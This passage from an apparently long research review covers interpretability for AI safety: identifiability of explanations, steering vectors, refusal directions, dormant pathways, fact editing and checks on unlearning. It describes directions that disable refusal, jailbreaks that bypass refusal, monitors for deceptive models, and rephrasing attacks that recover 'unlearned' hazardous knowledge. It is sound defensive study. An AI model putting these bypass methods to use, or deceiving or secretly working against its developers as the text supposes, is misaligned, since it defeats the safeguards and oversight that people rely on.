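The 53.5% figure is uncertain. It falls to 47.0% if phrases like "the circuit" are naming conventions, and the same model found a gap in only 41.9% of claims when it repeated the analysis through an automated pipeline. Seven language models agreed only moderately about how strong the wording was. The study also ignored hedges such as "may encode", so it measures how a hurried reader could misread the papers. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable. But a developer who takes "the circuit" literally will remove rival explanations from the list in step 2 without any evidence against them.

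### How well an explanation must separate concepts

Some tasks need an explanation to distinguish concepts more sharply than other tasks do. Joshi and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for each of three tasks, expressed as an equivalence class of ways to assign coordinates to a network's activations.

| Task | Minimal equivalence class | What the explanation may leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
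| Binary classification | Affine | Any reversible linear mixing, stretching or shifting of the coordinates |
| Steering | Blockwise | Mixing among the coordinates of one concept, but not between concepts |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | Only the order and scale of the coordinates |

Suppose a network stores the harmfulness of a prompt in a coordinate *u* and its language in a coordinate *v*, while a researcher's explanation uses *u + v* and *u − v*. The explanation mixes the two concepts, but a classifier for harmfulness can still work, because

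½[(*u + v*) + (*u − v*)] = *u*.

Training a probe finds this kind of combination automatically. But steering with the mixed coordinates would have unintended effects. If a developer raises *u + v* by 2 and leaves *u − v* alone, *u* and *v* each rise by 1, so the model might refuse more often and also start answering in another language.

Mixing coordinates within a concept does less damage. If refusal occupies several coordinates, a developer can push along an odd combination of them and still get more refusals. For example, the eleven refusal directions all raised refusals about equally, but with different wording. Editing a fact requires more, because a network might store the capitals of France and Germany in two coordinates of a single "capitals" block, and anyone who wants to change only the French one has to know which coordinate holds it.

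These minimums are proposals, and Joshi and colleagues leave open which classes are sufficient in practice. The classes describe only how a network represents concepts, so an explanation could separate every concept perfectly without showing whether the model uses them, or how many routes lead from them to a harmful output.

### A model with two routes to the same output

A very small example shows why the number of routes matters. Suppose a model has two units with activations *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. The model adds them to get a score, and gives a harmful output when

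*a + b ≥ 1*.

Units *a* and *b* are both 1 on ordinary harmful prompts and both 0 on benign ones. On a rare kind of prompt that nobody has tested, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

| Prompt | *a* | *b* | Unmodified model | Only *a* kept | Only *b* kept | 2 subtracted from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful | 1 | 1 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless |
| Benign | 0 | 0 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
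| Rare | 0 | 1 | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |

Team A deletes *b* and finds that the circuit {*a*} matches the model on every ordinary prompt, with zero circuit error. It concludes that *a* produces the harmful output. Team B deletes *a* instead, also finds zero error for {*b*}, and concludes that *b* produces the output. Neither team's evidence justifies its conclusion. Team A has seen the model with both units on, with both off, and with only *a* on. It hasn't seen the model with only *b* on, so it can't tell whether *a* is required or either unit alone is enough.

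**Control on tested inputs.** If the developer only wants to stop harmful outputs on ordinary prompts, subtracting 2 from the score works whichever team is right, because the score can't exceed 2 and so always ends up below 1. A developer who believed Team A might delete only *a*, which would fail because *b* keeps the score at 1. But one trial on an ordinary harmful prompt would reveal the mistake, so the developer doesn't have to settle the teams' disagreement beforehand.

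**Coverage of all routes.** Suppose the developer wants to rely on the claim "no harmful output without *a*", perhaps to justify a filter that checks only *a*. The claim is false, even though the circuit {*a*} passed its test. On the rare prompt, the filter would read 0, as it does on benign prompts, and let the harmful output through. To rely on this claim, the developer needs to know every route by which the output can arise. Team B's experiment provides the missing evidence, because deleting *a* on an ordinary harmful prompt leaves *b* on by itself. Covering every route is much harder in real models, since even 40 on-off units have more than a trillion combinations.

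A monitor for unusual processing needs a different kind of coverage. If it tracks only *b*, it reads 1 on the rare prompt, just as it does on any ordinary harmful prompt, so it would not raise an alarm. A monitor that tracks both units would read (0, 1), a pair that never occurs on ordinary prompts. It could flag that pair without an explanation of what the units do, as long as someone had chosen to track both.

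An investigator may want to know why the model gave one harmful output. On the rare prompt, deleting *b* would have prevented the output and deleting *a* would have changed nothing, so *b* was responsible. Someone who trusted Team A would blame the wrong unit and might retrain the model on the wrong data. On an ordinary harmful prompt, only deleting both units prevents the output, which philosophers call overdetermination. The investigator therefore needs both the general rule and a record of what the units did on that particular prompt.

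**Full uniqueness.** Even an explanation that meets all these demands may have rivals. Suppose someone proposes that the model's score is the larger of the two activations instead of their sum, so that the output is harmful when max(*a*, *b*) ≥ 1. Both explanations predict the same output for all four combinations of *a* and *b*, and the same deletions would prevent harmful output under either one. Subtracting 2 from the score would also prevent it under either one. The difference would matter to a developer looking for the weakest effective intervention, because subtracting 1 on an ordinary harmful prompt leaves the sum at the threshold of 1 but the maximum at 0. It would also matter if the units could be half active, because with *a = b = 0.5* the sum reaches the threshold and the maximum doesn't.

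Even knowing the one true mechanism would not guarantee control. Barez and colleagues point out that whether an intervention works also depends on other things, such as whether the rest of the network compensates for it.

### Is success on proxy tasks enough?

Some researchers prefer to judge explanations by their practical results. Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a real goal, such as catching a model that secretly works against its developers. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that should track progress towards the goal. The team tries the simplest methods first and keeps whatever works.

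The argument draws partly on the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but it was unclear how small the error had to be or what a smaller error was good for. The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they generally did not.

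Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. The two-route model supports their point. A filter that checks only *a* and the intervention that subtracts 2 both have perfect records on ordinary prompts, but on the rare prompt the filter fails and the intervention works. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their identical scores. The intervention works under every explanation consistent with the tests, whereas the filter works only if *a* is required.

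This reply requires less than a unique mechanism, since several explanations can remain if the method achieves the real goal under each of them. It also doesn't show that researchers need identifiability theory to discover failures. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse autoencoder probes performing poorly on new data, the same kind of result that Nanda and colleagues cite in favour of proxy tasks. The theory might have let researchers predict this failure, but only if they could check its assumptions, such as whether the training data varied each concept independently of the others.

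Proxy tasks can also expose explanations that nobody has listed. Suppose the two-route model had a third, rarely active unit that fed into the same score. The score could then reach 3, and subtracting 2 would leave it at 1, which is enough for a harmful output. Testing the intervention on a wide range of prompts might reveal this failure, but comparing Team A's and Team B's accounts would not.

Researchers risk getting better at the proxy without getting closer to the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on different data. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the programme but objects that this advice doesn't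 explain how to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal.

The decision test offers a partial answer. Researchers can look for an explanation that fits all the results so far but implies that the method will fail at the real goal, and then build inputs to test it. For example, the lie detector might be responding to the wording of an admission instead of to lying, and researchers could check this by testing it on lies told without any admission. This only helps with explanations that somebody has thought of.

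*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when a field tries to measure both understanding and successful intervention, the intervention metric crowds out the measure of understanding, so researchers should commit to one or the other. This warning about incentives may be fair, but the two aims overlap. Nanda and colleagues' proxy tasks include testing a falsifiable prediction from an explanation and trying to discover a goal that someone else has secretly trained into a model. A developer who subtracts 2 from a score needs less understanding than an investigator who has to explain the rare prompt, so a single standard for the whole field would suit one of them badly.

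Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be good enough, even if no one claims it is unique, when it lets people predict and control a network. The two-route model supports this for control. But both teams' explanations predict the model's behavior correctly on every ordinary prompt and give different predictions for the rare one, so whether an explanation predicts well enough depends on which inputs it has to cover.

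They also question whether a unique explanation is always attainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Having two such explanations poses no problem for a safety decision, because if they agree about every input and intervention, each option has the same consequences whichever is true.

### Aims that may require a look inside

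Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious programme of complete understanding to anyone whose main goal is a long-term guarantee against harmful behaviour. But the aims for which they consider it necessary to look inside the model don't by themselves require a unique explanation.

To find a hidden intention, researchers need to identify what caused the model's behavior in a particular case. A probe might detect deceptive reasoning, and researchers would then intervene on the model to check for a false alarm. If the signal is real, they need further analysis to find out why the model deceives. Explanations that give the same reason may differ on which components produced the deception, but this difference matters only if the developer plans to modify those components.

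Verifying that a capability is absent requires checking everywhere it could be. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, since a model may fail a test and still have it. Partial mechanistic analysis has the same weakness. In their example, a team examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that the model has no deception circuit, but the circuit could be in the other 70%. They want the team to state where it looked, for example only among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate influence on the output. Team A could defend the similarly limited claim that *a* was active whenever an ordinary prompt led to a harmful output.

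A developer can give a guarantee beyond the tested inputs only if the remaining explanations agree about the new inputs, or if the developer can find an option that is safe under every remaining explanation. Barez and colleagues also list understanding how a behaviour comes about. This is a scientific aim when pursued for its own sake, and the decision test doesn't apply to it until somebody names a choice that depends on the answer.

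Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if developers could guarantee a system's safety in some other way. By the decision test, no one would need it, at least to decide whether to deploy, because that decision would be the same under every explanation of the model's internals. The survey reports no agreement on whether developers will ever be able to give such a guarantee. In the near term, its authors expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss.

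## Steering a model's behaviour

A developer who deploys a steered model accepts all of the steering vector's effects on its outputs, including unintended ones. Different vectors can have much the same effect on a trait, which is often harmless. It becomes a problem when a developer wants to remove a behaviour completely or relies on the vector for untested inputs.

### Making and checking a steering vector

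The usual procedure starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a vector for formality from 50 such pairs. One pair set a request for a professional email about quarterly performance against a request to text a friend about how the quarter went. The developer runs the model on every prompt, records the activations *h* at one layer, usually at the last token, and averages the differences:

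*v = (1/n) Σ [ h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) ]*,

where *xᵢ⁺* is the prompt in pair *i* with more of the trait and *xᵢ⁻* the one with less. Averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair, such as the topic, but keeps everything the pairs have in common. If every formal prompt asks for an email and every informal one for a text message, the vector will encode the medium as well as the tone.

The developer then chooses a layer and a strength *α*, and adds *αv* to the activations while the model writes. Joad and colleagues chose the layer by testing candidates on prompts they had set aside. They then chose the smallest strength that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of harmless ones below a threshold. That strength was 100 in one model and 2.5 in another, so a strength that works in one model may not work in another.

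The first check is whether steering beats doing nothing. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts in four equal groups: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful ones it answered, harmless ones it refused and harmless ones it answered. The unsteered model therefore gets half of them right, and any effect of steering moves the score away from 50%. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a control vector, made in the same way but after shuffling which examples show the trait. If the control works as well as the real vector, the contrast between the prompts was irrelevant. The next tests are for side effects on fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety, and for performance on inputs unlike those that produced the vector.

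### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that nobody can recover a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour. Their proof has four steps.

1. Let *o(h)* be the scores the model gives to all possible next tokens when the activations at the chosen layer are *h*. For a small push, *o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv*. The matrix *J*, called the Jacobian, records how much each score changes when each activation rises slightly.
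2. Suppose a push along some direction *u* changes none of the scores, so that *Ju = 0*. The set of all such directions is the null space of *J*.
3. Adding *u* to the steering vector makes no difference, because *J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv*.
4. The same is true of every multiple of *u*, so infinitely many vectors steer the model identically.

For example, if a layer had three activations and later layers ignored the third, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) would have the same effect.

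The proof holds only to first order, with an error that grows with *α²*. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, so *u* would have to lie in the null space for every relevant prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space indirectly, by counting the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts and treating the rest as inert. If each prompt supplies one set of activations, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation, so more than 95% of a 4,096-dimensional layer would look inert even if the model used it. Pushing activations along a direction in which they hardly vary can also have a large effect.

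### Testing the claim on two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They altered *v* by adding a random vector of length one at right angles to it, then compared the text the models produced with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

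These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the altered vector still contains all of the original. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't give the length of *v*. If it were 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles would turn it by only about 6 degrees, and nobody would expect much to change.

An appendix reports a harder test, in which the added vector is as long as *v*. A vector in the null space would not change the next-token scores. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and the added vector moved them by a further 40.9. For truthfulness, the added vector had a larger effect than steering, 118.2 compared with 113.1.

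Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length moved the scores even further, so that the added vector's effect in Qwen was only 0.67 to 0.73 times as large. But replacing a vector means removing one and adding another, which is a change √2 times as long. A model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is within the range they found. They also suggest, more plausibly, that random pushes change the scores without moving the trait in any consistent direction. If so, steering for tone can survive a good deal of noise, but that would not make the two vectors equivalent, because the noise may alter things that a classifier for tone ignores.

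A second experiment avoided the overlap. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted another vector for each trait from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Cohen's *d* stayed below 0.27. The vectors for sentiment in Llama had the lowest similarity, −0.54, and a *d* of 0.19.

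Equal effects are good evidence that very different vectors can do the same job only if both vectors made the text more positive, since two vectors that do nothing also have equal effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but they report no effect size for steered against unsteered text. The only baseline is the zero point on a chart of trait scores at different strengths. Some of their other results also fit the claim poorly. When they tried 50 random directions for each trait, the mean *d* was above 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. It reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar prompts. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation and so would normally make *d* smaller.

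The basic point still holds, since anyone can add a direction that the later layers ignore. The experiments on refusal are more informative about the separate question of how different two useful steering vectors can be.

### One refusal direction or several

Directions other than the one identified in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* can also disable refusal. The search in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* required each new direction to be independent of all the earlier ones. These directions worked better than random vectors, but each tended to work less well than the one before. Either the search got harder as the constraints accumulated, or the model has only a few such directions.

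Jailbreaks can stop a model from refusing a request without stopping it from detecting harm. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

Joad and colleagues' eleven directions were almost interchangeable for increasing refusals, but not for removing them. Deleting the direction computed from safety prompts nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in other categories, such as incomplete questions and requests that treated it as a person. Only a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories suppressed refusals in every category.

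A possible reason, based on analysis with sparse autoencoders, is that the eleven kinds of refusal share a core of features, and each also has features of its own. Pushing the model along any of the directions engages the shared core, which is enough to make it refuse, but deleting one direction leaves other components intact. So a developer who wants to eliminate a behaviour has to know the forms it takes. Much safety work tries to eliminate behaviours, such as deceiving users or giving dangerous instructions.

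### Interventions through dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate their worry about dormant pathways with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

*y = 2h₂ + h₃*,

which always equals *x*. The first activation is disconnected, since nothing reads it. The second is dormant: it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The third carries the signal.

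When a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, replacing the third activation gives the expected output of 5. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two activations, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives the same output. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for the input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input of 5, so this patch adds (2, 2, 0). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch fully succeeds, although neither of the first two activations plays any part in the network's normal operation. Because the disconnected activation differs between the inputs, the patch also changes the dormant one, which then affects the output.

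Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on the benchmark of sentences with two names. They measured how far a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with anything above 100% meaning that the model on average preferred the wrong one. Patching all the activations in one part of layer 8 gave −8%, so that part seemed to contribute nothing. Patching the best single direction they found within it gave 46.7%, but this fell to 13.5% when they removed the portion of the direction that has no effect on later computation. By contrast, a direction in the running total to which every layer adds its results gave 140.7%, and 127.5% after the same removal. They call results like the 46.7% an interpretability illusion, and they found such directions even after replacing the weights in that part of layer 8 with random numbers.

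Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They note that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they would count that as a failure to find anything. They also argue that a good explanation would fail the test. In the small network, removing the part of the third activation's direction that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this new direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

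This second objection depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Wu and colleagues believe that rescaling would strengthen their case. But Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling to that length makes the output 5 again. The suspicious direction also gives 5 when rescaled. The rescaled test therefore can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, so the example doesn't settle the argument for either side.

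Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to identify what the network uses when it runs normally. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that rotating the small network's coordinates makes the suspicious direction look like the real one. They rely on indirect evidence, including how implausible it would be for every layer between two communicating components to contain signals that happen to cancel out. For Wu and colleagues, an explanation is an algorithm that correctly predicts how the network responds to a stated set of interventions, and they regard whatever those interventions reveal as a fact about the network.

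Wu and colleagues' standard is right for a developer who only wants the output to be 5. But a dormant pathway carries no signal in normal operation, so the model's ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to what happens when a vector activates that pathway. Such a vector needs wider testing than one that acts on a signal the model already uses.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Knowing where a model stores information may not tell a developer where to intervene. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this by editing a model's weights. They first used Causal Tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer predicts the answer. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and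 measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

Next, they used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying one layer at a time. If *p* is the probability of the false answer, the success of an edit is

rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) ÷ (1 − *p* before).

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

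ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held in harder conditions. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing and strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They conclude that tracing shows where information travels in a normal run, not where a change would best override it.

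One explanation for this is that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact by opening a dormant pathway, which the model wasn't using before. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions along single directions. When they removed the part of each direction that later weights ignore, the rewrite score fell below 0.001.

### When mechanistic knowledge helps control

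Knowing a mechanism can still improve steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a written instruction changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. They trained small models to set the strength for each token by imitating the effect of a prompt, and these models outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks.

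This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. Heyman and Vandeputte learned what a successful intervention does to the activations, while Hase and colleagues used Causal Tracing, which locates information in a run without any edit. For control, it helps to know what a particular intervention will do at the strength the developer plans to use.

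Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, builds a procedure around this requirement. A researcher pushes several components at once and records the change in some output, such as the model's tendency to refuse:

*y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + w*.

Here *a₁* is how hard the researcher pushes the first component, *x₁* is that component's unknown effect, and *w* is whatever the sum leaves out. The researcher tries different combinations of pushes, solves the resulting equations for the effects, and then predicts the results of new interventions at the intended strength. If the predictions are poor, the researcher first rescales all the effects by one factor. If that fails, the researcher adds terms such as *a₁a₂*, which allow one component's effect to depend on how hard another is pushed.

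The size of a push matters because a network's response doesn't scale linearly with it. Large pushes introduce errors from this nonlinearity, while very small ones produce changes that are hard to distinguish from noise. In one test, effects estimated from tiny pushes explained 81.8% of the variation in the results of larger ones. Fitting a single scaling factor raised this to 96.0%.

The detail required varied by case. For refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, a simple sum explained 98.3% of the variation in new results, and adding terms for pairs did not detectably improve the fit. On the names benchmark in GPT-2, Erramilli needed a term for the interaction between components that promote the correct name and components that oppose it.

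Erramilli also tested how much the accuracy of estimates affects control in a small model that tracks two hidden random processes. Across ten sets of estimates, larger errors went with worse control (rank correlation 0.95). Steering could also reach its target for one process while causing an unwanted change in the other, which checking only the target would miss. Accurate estimates are therefore worth having, but they don't have to come from a unique mechanism.

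### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer can often change a model's behaviour without looking inside it, by prompting it or training it further. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared several ways of intervening on interpretable features and found that they often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark with 500 steering targets, reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this. They found that with a better method for selecting and labelling features, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights.

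The most detailed comparison is by Yang and colleagues, who tested 23 methods on two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One of their scores combines how clearly a reply expresses the target concept (*C*), how well it answers the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it is (*F*), each from 0 to 2:

overall = 3 ÷ (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A reply full of the concept that ignores the user's question therefore scores nothing. They measured other side effects separately, including changes in mathematical ability, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

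Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both concept expression and side effects. Methods that learned their intervention through training tended to balance the two better than methods that computed it directly, such as the mean-difference method. Heyman and Vandeputte's method expressed the concept strongly in the larger model, but with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures.

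These were small models from 2024, and the targets were mostly concepts to mention, not safety behaviours. Averaging the side effects could also hide a serious one, such as weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Still, other work supports the same conclusion. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering can match or beat prompting on the coarsest goals but falls well behind as the goals become more specific. Steering is attractive mainly because a developer can adjust its strength continuously, which an instruction doesn't allow.

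### New inputs and combined vectors

Yang and colleagues also built vectors in English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often survived, but the side effects tended to grow, and replies became less relevant and fluent. A developer who checked only for the intended effect would have approved vectors that damaged the model's answers.

Combining vectors creates further problems, even when each works well alone. Suppose two refusal vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is typical of those Joad and colleagues found. Adding both at strength 1 moves the activations by 1.5 along each of them, half as far again as the developer intended. Reducing the strengths can correct for this overlap. It can't correct for an interaction in the later layers, where one vector changes how the model responds to the other. If *f* is some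 measure of the output, the interaction is

*f(h + u + v) − f(h + u) − f(h + v) + f(h)*,

which is zero only if the separate effects add up. Measuring it means running the model with both vectors, so two separate approvals don't amount to approval of the pair.

### What a developer has to show

A steering vector that works is enough when the developer wants more or less of some trait, the inputs resemble the tested ones, and mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. Examples include making a chatbot more formal and reducing its refusals of harmless medical questions, as long as it still refuses harmful ones. The vector may mix the components of one concept, in line with Joshi and colleagues' minimum for steering, but it shouldn't mix in other concepts. Developers can check this by testing for side effects, without identifying a mechanism.

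For new inputs of a familiar kind, the developer can rely on sampling. If a steered model makes no mistakes on *n* prompts drawn at random from those it will receive in use, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 200 prompts, that is about 1.5%. This bound no longer holds if users change what they ask, or if somebody searches for a prompt on which the steering vector fails.

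If steering has to hold in those conditions, developers need evidence about the routes by which the model can produce the behaviour, as well as error rates. After deleting a direction, researchers should search the steered model for other directions that still produce the behaviour, including forms of the behaviour that didn't contribute to the original vector. They should test the intervention at its final strength, together with any other vectors that will be used with it, and measure side effects separately on each unfamiliar kind of input. If a plausible explanation still includes a route that the vector misses, the developer has to test that route directly or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the vector.

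## Verifying that a model has unlearned something

Unlike a steering vector, unlearning changes a model's weights. A developer who reports that it worked could mean that the model fails when asked for the knowledge, or that the model no longer has it, so that no route to it remains, including routes nobody has tested. The first claim may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but a company that publishes them needs the second, because anyone can then retrain the model.

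Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the second claim an exact meaning. Take a question that guesswork can't settle, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model trained in a world where the answer was 1949. Write *Y* for the answer, *θ* for the trained weights and *U* for the unlearning procedure. The condition is

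*I(U(θ); Y) = 0*,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

One correct circuit can't establish this, because another route may lead to the same answer, as in the model with two units.

### What unlearning methods change

Most methods train the model further on two collections of text, a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material to keep. Gradient difference, one of the simplest, minimises

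*L = −L*(forget) + *α L*(retain),

where each term on the right is the model's prediction error on that set. Training therefore makes the model worse at the first set while keeping it good at the second. Representation misdirection, or RMU, acts on activations instead. It pushes the activations for forget-set text in a random direction and holds those for other text close to their original values. Other methods train the model on wrong answers, or first look for the parameters that store the knowledge and change only those.

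These methods penalise correct outputs or familiar activations but none directly penalises stored information, so a model can avoid the penalties without losing what it learned.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. No method that works on outputs could be expected to do better. Yet when both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network with random weights, trained to copy the English-only model in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied. The fast relearning therefore came from the bilingual model's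 old weights rather than from the copying.

### Asking in other ways

The easiest check is to ask about the supposedly forgotten material in forms that the unlearning procedure didn't use. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods this way, including RMU, in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They found that rephrasing a question in simple ways, or putting five example questions before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

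If a model gives answers that nobody could guess, the knowledge hasn't been removed. But a high score on multiple-choice questions isn't always evidence of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of four-option biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

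A model's failure to answer varied questions rules out only the routes to the knowledge that those questions would have used. Deeb and Roger cite RMU, which withstood many automated attacks but failed against handwritten prompts. Asking more questions would not solve the problem in principle, because Lee and colleagues' two models gave nearly the same outputs but still differed in what they had stored.

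### Probing the layers

A probe can sometimes find knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tests for this by training a small decoder at every layer of various unlearned models to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. Across three benchmarks, the unlearning methods had mostly left the knowledge in the hidden layers and made the final decoding step insensitive to it.

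A probe may still detect a forgotten class after unlearning has worked, so its score should be compared with the score on a network retrained without that class. Image classifiers are useful for this comparison because retraining them from scratch is practical. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), four methods reduced a network's accuracy on a forgotten class of images to nearly zero, while linear probes on its internal features still recognised the class 70% to 83% of the time. But a network retrained without those images scored 45.1% on the same kind of probe. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also reports substantial probe accuracy for retrained networks. A network that can recognise cats and horses has many of the features that a probe needs to pick out dogs. Only the 25 to 38 points above the retrained network's score are evidence that the methods left something behind.

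*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) makes this comparison the standard. Researchers train several networks from scratch without the forgotten data, using different random seeds, and measure the range of their probe scores at each layer. If an unlearned network scores far above that range, it still contains hidden information about the data. A score far below the range means that unlearning erased more than retraining would have, which an outsider can also detect. The researchers have to report scores for every layer, because an unlearning method could leave the information in a layer that nobody probed.

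Probes can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes score poorly on RMU models even though jailbreaks still extract answers from them. A probe reads the activations that a particular prompt produces, and a fact can remain in the weights without appearing in those activations. A low score therefore rules out only information that the probe could have read at the layers and on the prompts tested.

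### Inspecting the parameters

Another approach is to check whether unlearning altered the weights that stored the knowledge. Normally nobody knows which weights those are. If researchers use an attribution method to choose them, they are measuring agreement with that method, which might be wrong.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by deciding in advance which weights would hold the knowledge. They divided profiles of 1,200 fictional people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They then trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters so that each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three of the groups became the forget set.

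A method's score was how often a random weight assigned to the forget set showed stronger signs of the unlearning edit than a random weight from elsewhere. Editing without regard to this assignment would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three current methods scored 0.515, so it had hardly favoured the right weights. Yet the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten nearly as much as it did with a method given the locations of those weights.

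An ordinary model has no such record, and the same localisation method can select different modules each time it is run. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reran one method with different random seeds on three models. The number of modules that two runs had in common, divided by the number that appeared in either run, was 0.65 to 0.74. If both runs select equally many modules, 15% to 21% of each selection is missing from the other. The paper's explanation is that neighbouring modules often have similar effects, so different runs swap one for another. This is reassuring if the aim is to find the right region of the network, but worrying if the aim is to remove what the model learned, because a module that one run left out may be able to do the job of one that it included.

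### Retraining as a test

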